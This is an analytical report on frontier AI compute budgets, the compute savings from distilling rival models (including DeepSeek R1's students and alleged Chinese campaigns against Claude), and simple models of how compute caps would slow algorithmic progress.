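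The filing splits compute spending between R&D and customers without separating out final runs, but their cost can be roughly estimated from Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a run of that size takes about 70 million H100-hours, or $140 million at $2 per hour. R&D took more than half of the half-year's $8.9 billion compute spending, or at least $4.45 billion, so one such run would be at most about 3% of R&D compute. Anthropic released several models, and some probably took more than 10^26 FLOP, so the share for all of them could be near OpenAI's 10%.

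In September 2026 Anthropic also began to publish how it divides its R&D compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company wants other labs to report the same measurements and calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

In a single week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Within the R&D that AI carried out, the safety share was about 12%. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative because it left out work that improves both safety and capability, and the compute for its safety classifiers. It also says the percentage is a poor measure of effort, since safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier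 model.

A rival that only wants to match Claude's capabilities would save about 6% of the R&D compute by dropping everything Anthropic counts as safety research. It could save much more on capability experiments.

The same disclosure suggests that internal agents are becoming a more important use of compute. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions, and Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic did not publish how much of its compute these agents used.

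### Comparing whole budgets

According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

Spending has risen quickly since then. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Part of Anthropic's increase reflects higher prices. Sacra, which analyses company finances, notes that Anthropic bought $5 billion of relatively expensive short-term compute, so its stock of usable chips may have grown more slowly than its spending.

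Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI had an estimated 10% to 15% of the world total, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of a million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000.

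These are tentative estimates of the chips each lab could use, including rented chips, which make up most of the total for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's figure is more certain than the others because the company published the power capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI had to guess how much of Google's and Meta's compute went to their AI labs instead of to advertising, recommendations or cloud customers.

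### From 10^25 FLOP to chips for a year

Suppose a lab plans a final run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s in BF16. At 25% utilisation, the midpoint of Denain and Wu's range for pretraining, the calculation is:

1. **Find the chip-hours for the final run.** Dividing 10^25 FLOP by 25% of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second gives about 4 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or 11.2 million chip-hours.
2. **Convert them into chips for a year.** A year has 8,760 hours, so the final run would occupy about 1,280 chips.
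3. **Divide by the final runs' share of R&D spending.** If every chip-hour costs the same, this gives the chips needed for the whole R&D programme.

| Ratio used | Final runs' share | H100s for a year | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 5,700 | $99 million |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 10,400 | $183 million |
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 13,400 | $234 million |

The lab would need between 5,700 and 13,400 chips for a year, or roughly 4 to 10 times as many as for the final run alone. This range comes entirely from the range in the final runs' share of compute, and that share is more uncertain than the table suggests. Based on the interval for MiniMax without its Hailuo models, the lab would need anywhere from 5,500 to 20,000 chips.

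Utilisation has little effect on the total calculated from the MiniMax and Z.ai ratios. At 40% utilisation, the planned run would need only 800 chips, but if those two companies had also achieved 40%, their own final runs would have cost less and taken a smaller share of their budgets. These two changes roughly cancel out. The assumed price does affect the total, because if the companies paid $3 per chip-hour instead of $2, their budgets bought a third fewer hours.

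The ratios compare a year or so of research with all the models a lab released over a similar period. A lab that uses the same research for several models needs less compute per model, while a newcomer building its first may need more. A follower could also skip some of the research. If it skipped half, it would need about 7,300 chips at OpenAI's ratio, rather than 13,400. A lab that did all the research and also served customers in the same proportion as OpenAI did in 2024 would need about 18,000.

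A lab with DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would need seven or eight months for the final run, but about three to six and a half years for the full R&D programme. Even the 13,400 chips would take up less than 1% of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

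## Estimating how much compute distillation saves

A lab can shorten both its final training run and its research by training on the outputs of a stronger model. Estimates of how much this reduces compute range from a factor of a few for broad ability to a factor of a hundred or more on a single benchmark. They vary because "distillation" covers two methods that give the student model different amounts of information, and because some estimates leave out compute that others include.

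### Full probabilities and plain text

At each position in a text, a language model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "I really like", a teacher might give "chocolate" 30%, "music" 20% and "gravel" almost nothing. In ordinary pretraining, the student learns only from the token that actually comes next, by raising its probability. In distillation as researchers originally defined it, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities, so it also learns which other tokens were reasonable.

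This method requires the teacher's probabilities at every position, so in practice the lab has to run the teacher itself. It can easily do this with its own models or with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Companies that sell access to closed models normally return only text, so an outside lab trains its student on that text as if a person had written it. Epoch AI notes that calling this distillation stretches the term, but the dispute over Chinese labs is about this practice.

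Text carries less information than the full probabilities, because each position records a single choice. But a strong teacher can write long worked solutions to hard problems, which are scarce on the web. If the problems have known answers, the lab can discard wrong solutions before training.

### When distilling beats ordinary training

The most careful measurements of distillation from a teacher's full probabilities are in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that a student's size, the number of tokens it trains on and its teacher's loss determine the student's pretraining loss. The teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss. Their fitted formula predicted the losses to within about 1%.

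For a student of a given size, distilling beat ordinary training with the same resources only under two conditions:

1. **The student's training is short enough.** With few tokens, the teacher's probabilities teach the student more per token. With enough tokens, ordinary training catches up and then does better, because imitating a teacher limits how far the student can improve. The crossover comes later for larger students.
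2. **The teacher already exists or has other uses.** If the lab has to train a teacher just to produce one student, it does better to spend all the compute on training the student directly.

The cost of the teacher enters through this formula, simplified here for large models:

total FLOP ≈ (6 × N_S × D_S) + (2 × N_T × D_S) + (6 × N_T × D_T)

N_S and D_S are the student's parameters and training tokens, and N_T and D_T are the teacher's. The first term is the student's training. The second is the forward pass in which the teacher calculates its probabilities for the student's tokens, and the third is the teacher's own pretraining. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion parameters, pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, teaches a student with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens:

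| What the lab pays for | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Student's training only | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Student's training and running the teacher | 5.2 × 10^22 |
| Student's training and teacher's pretraining, with stored probabilities | 1.21 × 10^24 |
| All three | 1.25 × 10^24 |

The same student therefore takes about 100 times as much compute in the last case as in the first. A lab that distils from a rival's commercial model is in the first case if we count only the compute on its own chips. It pays the rival to run the teacher, which the rival has already pretrained. Distillation reduces the compute a follower needs, but not the compute needed to reach a capability for the first time.

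Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher beyond a certain point made the student worse, because a weak student could no longer imitate it well. A small student may therefore learn more from a mid-sized model than from the best one available.

These results cover pretraining on English web text, with models far smaller than those at the frontier. They don't measure how much compute a lab saves by fine-tuning a large model on text generated by another company's model.

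### The costs a student still bears

A lab that distils from a commercial model still has to pay for several things:

- **A base model.** Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers works because the student has already learned language, facts and code in pretraining. The lab can pretrain a base itself or download an open-weight one.
- **The teacher's tokens.** At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $40,000 and 100 billion would cost $1 million. The lab also pays for answers that it later discards.
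- **Fine-tuning.** This takes the usual 6 operations per active parameter for each token.
- **Its own RL.** The student has to practise if it is to go beyond imitating the teacher's solutions.

The lab also needs research compute to choose the prompts, test mixtures of data and evaluate the result. Estimates usually differ most in whether they count the compute used to pretrain the base model. A lab that downloads a base model uses none of its own compute on pretraining, but another developer had to pretrain that model, and under a strict compute cap there may be no developer able to do so.

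### DeepSeek's R1 and its students

DeepSeek published a detailed example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It built the training set by having a partly trained version of R1 solve each problem several times and keeping only the correct solutions, which produced about 600,000 reasoning samples. It then added about 200,000 samples on subjects such as writing and factual questions, many of them from the data it had used for V3.

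The full set had 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. Mathematics and code made up about 92% of the tokens. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on two or three passes through the data, without any RL.

Epoch AI says these students learned from R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on text. The example is therefore a fair guide to what an outside lab could do with a closed model, if the model's text includes its reasoning.

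The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, MATH-500 is an easier set of mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
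| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Every student scored below R1 on every test, but the gap varied by test. On MATH-500, the smallest student reached 86% of R1's score and beat GPT-4o, a far more expensive model. On GPQA Diamond it scored 33.8%, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four options. Mathematics scores alone would therefore lead an analyst to greatly overestimate what a small student can do. The two smallest Qwen students also started from base models that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, which inflates their scores on the mathematics tests.

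Small differences between students' scores mean little. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports scores from 60% to 80% in repeated tests of the same 32-billion-parameter student. The average was about 71%, close to the figure DeepSeek got by averaging 64 attempts at each problem.

### The compute behind the 32-billion-parameter student

One pass through the 4.3 billion tokens takes:

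6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 8.3 × 10^20 FLOP

Two or three passes therefore take 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. At 40% utilisation in BF16, this is about 1,200 to 1,700 H100-hours, or less than $4,000 at $2 an hour.

Pretraining the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP if Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens, the figure usually given for the Qwen2.5 series. Fine-tuning on R1's text added between 0.05% and 0.07% to that.

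Including pretraining, the student used nearly as much compute as R1, which Epoch AI estimates took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and still scored lower. The low fine-tuning cost covers only adding reasoning to a base model the lab already has, so it doesn't show that a lab could build the whole model for a few thousand dollars.

Most of the saving came from skipping R1's post-training. DeepSeek used 147,000 H800-hours for R1 and its forerunner R1-Zero, including preparing the training data. That is about 100 times the chip-hours that the student's fine-tuning should take on similar chips.

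DeepSeek also tested RL as an alternative to distillation on the same 32-billion-parameter base. After more than 10,000 training steps, the RL model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the distilled student, and it also did worse on the three other tests. With 512 attempts per step, the run generated over 5 million attempts. If these averaged 5,000 tokens, RL took roughly 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, about three to four times the compute for fine-tuning the student. The difference in chip-hours would be larger, because RL uses chips less efficiently.

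A much smaller set of examples can produce a large gain on a narrow range of tasks. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) fine-tuned the same base on 920 solutions from R1, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.8% to 61.2%. Three versions trained with RL on 8,000 to 57,000 problems scored between 27.3% and 50.6%. If the 920 solutions were as long as DeepSeek's mathematics samples, one pass over them took about 10^18 FLOP.

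The model probably learned from the nine hundred solutions how to make better use of what it already knew from pretraining, since it can hardly have learned much new mathematics from so few. The prompts were past AIME problems, so they closely matched the main test. But the model also improved in science, where its GPQA Diamond score rose from 34.9% to 60.0%.

### Broad and narrow savings

Policy questions usually concern models that are good at many things. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that distillation probably reduces the compute needed to train such a model several-fold, but less than tenfold. It called this a weak guess based on three pieces of evidence.

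Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining an undistilled Qwen model would have needed to match the scores of DeepSeek's distilled models. The saving was several-fold on GPQA Diamond and several orders of magnitude on MATH. The two results differ too much for either to serve as a general rate. The fine-tuning data was mostly mathematics and code, which helps explain the larger saving on MATH.

Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Because the models were the same size, Olmo 3 used a sixth of the pretraining compute. But distillation was only one part of its training, and better data selection or other methods could explain some of the saving. Epoch AI therefore treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation contributed in this case, and the comparison doesn't establish a lower limit.

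The remaining evidence comes from OpenAI's "mini" models, smaller versions distilled from the company's main ones. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models' speed suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the main ones. If so, and if they were trained on as many tokens, training them took several times less compute.

OpenAI has not published the models' sizes or token counts. A preference vote on everyday questions also may not reveal weaknesses on hard tasks, and the mini models do worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge. OpenAI could also use its own models' full output probabilities, so an outside lab working only from their text might save less compute.

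To estimate how much compute distillation takes, an analyst can divide the compute the capability would take without a teacher by a saving factor, s. If a broad capability would take 10^25 FLOP, s = 3 gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and s = 6 gives 1.7 × 10^24. For a narrow capability, such as solving competition mathematics, s could be 100 or more if the student already has a suitable base.

The saving from distillation should not be applied on top of a catch-up rate for algorithmic efficiency that already includes it. The estimate of about tenfold a year came partly from follower models, some of which had learned from stronger ones, so dividing the compute requirement by ten for a year's progress and then by three for distillation would count part of the saving twice. A rate estimated without known distilled models, such as the sixfold one from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoids most of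 this problem.

A follower can distil only from models it can query, which also limits how far distillation can take it. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored about 7 points higher than its best released one on the company's index. Epoch AI notes that leading labs could widen this gap by keeping their strongest models to themselves or offering them only to selected customers.

### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

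Some researchers think distillation is mainly useful for preparing a model for RL, and that people therefore overestimate it. In RL, a grader can reward a model only when some of its attempts succeed, and training on a teacher's worked solutions raises the success rate at the start. After that, the model learns mostly from its own attempts, and the teacher's text adds little. On this view, the big gains in reasoning come from RL, which a lab has to run with its own compute even if it distils, so losing access to American models would not slow Chinese labs much.

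R1-Zero is good evidence that a teacher is not essential. DeepSeek trained it from the V3 base using RL alone, without any example solutions, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1, which was first trained on thousands of example solutions, reached 79.8%.

A base model can pick up other models' reasoning from web pages, in which case RL doesn't start entirely from scratch. DeepSeek therefore repeated the test on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. With RL it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version, so it had learned to reason better without a reasoning teacher. A model of the same size distilled from R1 scored far higher, at 55.5%, but it had a newer base.

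How much a teacher helps also depends on the strength of the base model. In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on AIME from RL, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Weak base models like these may need a teacher to improve at all, while for a base as strong as V3, a teacher seems to save time and compute at the start.

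A lab without a teacher could pay experts to write solutions, as the leading American labs already do on a large scale. It could also have its own model attempt each problem many times and train on the attempts that succeed. Hiring experts takes money and time but hardly any compute, so a count of FLOP will miss some of what distillation saves. Generating more attempts uses compute, which makes it harder for a lab under a cap.

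Distillation and RL are not quite as separate as this argument suggests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for RL, and adds that labs can use a teacher to write tens of thousands of practice tasks. If so, the teacher contributes to RL, which this argument treats as not needing a teacher. The student's developer still has to supply the chips for RL, and Epoch AI, citing the researcher Nathan Lambert, thinks that reasoning across a wide range of tasks usually requires large-scale RL.

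### Whether a student can beat its teacher

On 23 April 2026, a White House memorandum stated that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and seem comparable only on selected benchmarks. DeepSeek's student models fit this description, since all scored below R1.

A day later, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) offered a counterexample. Z.ai's GLM 5.1, which critics say Z.ai distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 on a private cybersecurity test. The test has ten scenarios in which a model must find and exploit a real vulnerability, with a budget of 5 million or 25 million tokens. The vulnerabilities are not public, so a developer could not have trained its model on the answers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which faces a similar accusation, also beat Opus 4.6.

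This was a recent change. The previous large Qwen model had scored well on public benchmarks but badly on this test, which is consistent with the memo. Lebovic also points out that ten security scenarios do not represent everything a model can do, and that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM 5.1.

The comparison may also understate the ability of Opus 4.6, because Anthropic builds safeguards against cyberattacks into its products and these could have lowered the model's score. In addition, no one has established how much GLM 5.1 learned from Opus.

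Still, there is no good reason to expect a teacher to set a firm limit on its student. A student also learns from its own pretraining and RL, and perhaps from several teachers with different strengths. Even in pretraining, Busbridge and colleagues saw some students reach a lower loss than their teachers. The memo's claim is reasonable for a model that only imitates its teacher, but not for one whose developer adds a lot of other training.

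### The scale of the alleged campaigns

Anthropic has published the most specific figures on distillation by Chinese labs. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June 2026, it accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. It had attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three other labs in February, bringing the total to about 45 million.

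Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from its exchanges, assuming about 10,000 tokens each, a figure Lambert suggested. The table uses 10,000 tokens per exchange for all four labs, and also a lower figure of 5,000, which is close to the average length of the R1 samples.

| Lab | Alleged exchanges | Tokens at 5,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
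| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.75 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 17 billion | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 65 billion | 130 billion |
| Alibaba, to June | 28.8 million | 144 billion | 288 billion |

The figure for Alibaba had grown to 151 million by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. At the same lengths, this would be 0.8 to 1.5 trillion tokens.

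Even the lower estimates for MiniMax and Alibaba are many times the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train its student models. But these estimates may greatly overstate the amount of useful training text. Anthropic says the MiniMax campaign focused on coding by AI agents, and each exchange in such work can repeat much of the earlier conversation. The labs may also have discarded many answers, or queried Claude just to compare it with their own models.

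Anthropic produced these counts itself, deciding which traffic to classify as distillation and which lab to link it to. It reports high confidence in the links and says other companies saw some of the same activity. Its commercial stake in the dispute is another reason for caution.

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA also accused six Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves U.S. Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). That figure is too vague to confirm Anthropic's totals.

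China's commerce ministry replied that the American accusations have no basis in fact or law (Caixin, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*, 2026). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that distillation is a common technique and that the allegations are meant to hold back China's progress (*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Neither response addresses the number of exchanges.

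Chip controls can limit the follower's base model and its RL, but they barely affect the step of training on the teacher's text. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters once on 100 billion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used for V3's pretraining. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3 could do it in about eight hours. So Anthropic is only partly convincing when it argues that distillation on this scale itself requires advanced chips and that the campaigns therefore strengthen the case for controlling them.

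### Dividing the credit for Chinese progress

American officials and companies have made strong claims about how much distillation contributes. In the advisory, the three agencies called it "the core" of the six companies' strategy, according to Caixin Global. Anthropic attributes the Chinese labs' rapid progress "in significant part" to capabilities taken from American models. An article in Just Security concluded that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". None of them gives a percentage, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure the role of distillation in Chinese AI as a whole.

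We can't work out that percentage from the number of exchanges. Anthropic alleges nearly 90 times as many exchanges for MiniMax as for DeepSeek, but nobody suggests that MiniMax gained 90 times as much capability. The experiment with 920 solutions shows that a small, well-chosen set can matter a great deal. Anthropic can also only count exchanges with its own model, and DeepSeek may have learned more from other models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models.

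Ivanov found that about half of the recent progress in open-weight models came from something other than lower pretraining loss. This does not isolate the effect of distillation either, because that half has several possible causes. Some of distillation's effect may also be in the other half, since adding a teacher's text to the pretraining data can lower the loss.

How much of a compute gap distillation explains depends heavily on the estimated saving. As a rough example, suppose a Chinese lab matches an American model with a tenth of the compute. On a multiplicative scale, a threefold saving from distillation would explain 48% of the difference, and a sixfold saving would explain 78%. A 1.5-fold saving, which the evidence for broad ability does not rule out, would explain only 18%. The rest would have to come from copied methods, the lab's own innovations or inefficiency in the American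 run.

The calculation also assumes that each cause works independently. In practice, a good base model and a capable research team make a teacher's outputs more useful, so part of the gain comes from the combination. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter experiment comes closest to separating the causes, because it compared distillation and RL on the same base model. A comparable test for a leading Chinese lab would need two versions of a frontier model, trained in the same way except that only one learned from American models' outputs. No lab has published such a test. Delays after new anti-distillation safeguards could provide indirect evidence, if the labs did not lose access to chips at the same time.

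## Predicting what a cap would do to progress

A first prediction of what a cap would do needs only estimates of how fast compute and algorithmic efficiency grow. But it assumes that labs would keep finding better methods at the same rate with less compute. If better methods come mainly from experiments that use many chips, a cap would slow progress more than predicted.

### Freezing one lab's compute

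Suppose a lab's physical compute grows k-fold a year and its algorithmic efficiency grows a-fold. Its effective compute then grows by a factor of k × a. In logarithms the two add up, so the growth rate is ln k + ln a. A cap that freezes physical compute removes the first term:

share of the growth rate that remains = ln a / (ln a + ln k)

With k = 4 and a = 6, the share is 1.79 / (1.79 + 1.39), or 56%. Effective compute would grow sixfold a year instead of 24-fold, and the lab would need about 21 months to make the progress it used to make in a year. Measuring progress on a logarithmic scale is right if each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about the same number of points to an index such as the ECI.

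Here, a should be the yearly improvement in frontier efficiency, not the faster catch-up rate. A threefold gain would leave 44% of the growth rate, and a tenfold gain would leave 62%. The result depends less on k. If compute had been growing fivefold a year instead of fourfold, a sixfold gain would leave 53%.

### Holding a rival's compute fixed

Now suppose a rival has g times less compute than the leader and cannot get more. It can match the leader's present model once methods have become g times as efficient. Setting a^t = g gives:

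lag in years = ln g / ln a

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Lag with a hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 31 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 13 months |

These lags apply only to the model the leader has today. If the leader's compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the model it trains next year will take 40 times the rival's compute. At a sixfold gain a year, the rival will match that model after 25 months instead of 15. Each further year of such growth adds about nine months to the lag.

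A cap could instead keep the rival's compute at a tenth of the leader's while both amounts grow fourfold a year. The lag would then stay at ln g / (ln a + ln k), or about nine months. Even from the same tenfold gap, a cap that freezes the rival's compute can therefore have a very different effect from one that lets it grow at the same rate as the leader's.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance as it gets cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, partly because chips improved. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance every year, so the developer with the largest budget can reach new levels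 first.

The lag formula describes the access effect. In the example with a sixfold gain, the rival matches the leader's old model after 15 months, so the leader is no longer the only one with that capability. The leader still has the better model, because by then it has about 59 times the effective compute that went into the old one.

The performance effect matters more if the aim is to stay ahead, and the access effect matters more if the concern is one dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues add that a lead shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has helped little with that task since.

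Both formulas assume the cap leaves a unchanged. The lag formula also assumes the rival gets every improvement as soon as the leader does. If the rival learned only some of the new methods, and its efficiency rose 2.45-fold a year instead of sixfold, a tenfold gap would take 31 months to close. Methods that save proportionally more compute in large runs, as the transformer did, would also lengthen the lag.

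### Innovations that need little compute

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines whether past improvements in pretraining needed much compute to develop. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3 and traced each one to the paper that introduced it. Barnett measured the compute used to develop each innovation as the total FLOP needed to train all the models in that paper and, where possible, also calculated the combined speed of the chips.

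The original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including its trials of variant designs, on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took hardly any operations. Most of these perform the same calculation more efficiently, so their inventors did not have to train a whole model to show that they worked. Some needed many chips instead, such as ZeRO, which spreads a model's stored numbers over many chips and needed the capacity of about 50 H100s.

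Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under two strict caps. About half fit under a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and about half under a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls were unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which probably have enough chips for this kind of research.

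A cap on operations can be much stricter than a cap on hardware. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s can match GPT-2's training compute in about a week and perform 10^23 FLOP in a year, so a patient team could carry out most of the experiments on Barnett's list. Barnett's example of a cap on operations is 10^21 FLOP a month. The experiments behind DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design took 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or ten years of that allowance.

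Recent innovations needed far more compute than older ones. All eight from 2024 needed more than it took to train GPT-2, and most needed at least 30 times as much. Barnett could not calculate the chip capacity for any of them, so the result for eight H100s is based on older innovations.

The compute used for innovations that took a significant number of operations rose 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, although they would still be a tenth to a hundredth of what labs used for frontier models in 2025.

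The list also has survivorship bias, because it contains only ideas that worked and that a leading developer adopted. The papers leave out most failed attempts and early trials. On the published figures, 21 of the 36 innovations fit under the GPT-2 limit. Even if including the unreported trials multiplied the compute for every innovation by ten, 15 would still fit, mainly because nine needed almost no compute.

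The count also gives every innovation the same weight, which matters more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer and the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data produced most of the measured gain in pretraining efficiency. The transformer fits easily under both limits, but the study behind the 2022 correction used 10^23 FLOP, about 50 times the GPT-2 limit.

The experiments in an innovation's first paper may also take much less compute than the experiments that persuade a lab to use it, especially if the innovation's advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did. Barnett acknowledges that later validation at scale often takes more compute than the original research.

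Other omissions could change the result in either direction. The list includes some published work from closed labs such as OpenAI, but it leaves out their unpublished methods and post-training. Researchers short of compute would also have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner. Barnett therefore treats the compute estimates as a lower limit on what researchers used, but not on what they needed.

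Barnett's evidence is most persuasive for freezing a leading lab's compute at its current level. Such a lab could repeat any experiment on the list many times, so a freeze would not put individual discoveries out of reach for years. It would stop growth in the number and size of experiments the lab can run. A list of successful papers can't show whether progress needs that growth.

### If better methods depend on compute

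Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that it does. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

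Their argument has five steps:

1. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute: Y = F(A × C). C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency.
2. Experiments produce better methods: dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ. E is the compute for experiments, λ describes how much additional experiments help, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find.
3. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can hold steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. Over time, efficiency therefore grows at λ/β times the rate of experiment compute.
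4. From step 1, the growth rate of Y is ε × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A). Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%.
5. If training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total. The growth rate of Y is then ε × (1 + λ/β) × the growth rate of R&D compute.

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model means that ε was constant. The time horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. In the simpler formula, the same slowdown in compute, from fourfold to twofold a year, would leave 78% of the growth rate at a sixfold gain.

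The difference is clearer under a complete freeze on compute. Whitfill and colleagues quote a λ/β of 0.95 for OpenAI. If we use that ratio, set β to 1 and assume compute had been growing fourfold a year, effective compute would grow at 31% of its previous rate in the first year of the freeze, 17% in the second and 11% in the third, because ideas keep getting harder to find and the lab can't run more experiments to compensate. With the same assumptions, the simpler formula gives 49% every year.

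Whitfill and colleagues also considered a version in which human researchers contribute to better methods. Halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The researchers matter more under a freeze. If a lab's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, this version implies that progress would settle at about 14% of its previous rate instead of falling towards zero.

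To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. In both families, the time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, with a similar slope. Ten times the compute gave about 2.8 times the time horizon. They estimated most time horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them directly, and the line flattened slightly for the largest models.

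This supports a constant ε, but it cannot show that better methods depend on compute, because the models in a family share the same methods. Historical trends cannot show it either, because compute and staff grew together for years, and the data would look much the same if researchers had produced most of the improvements.

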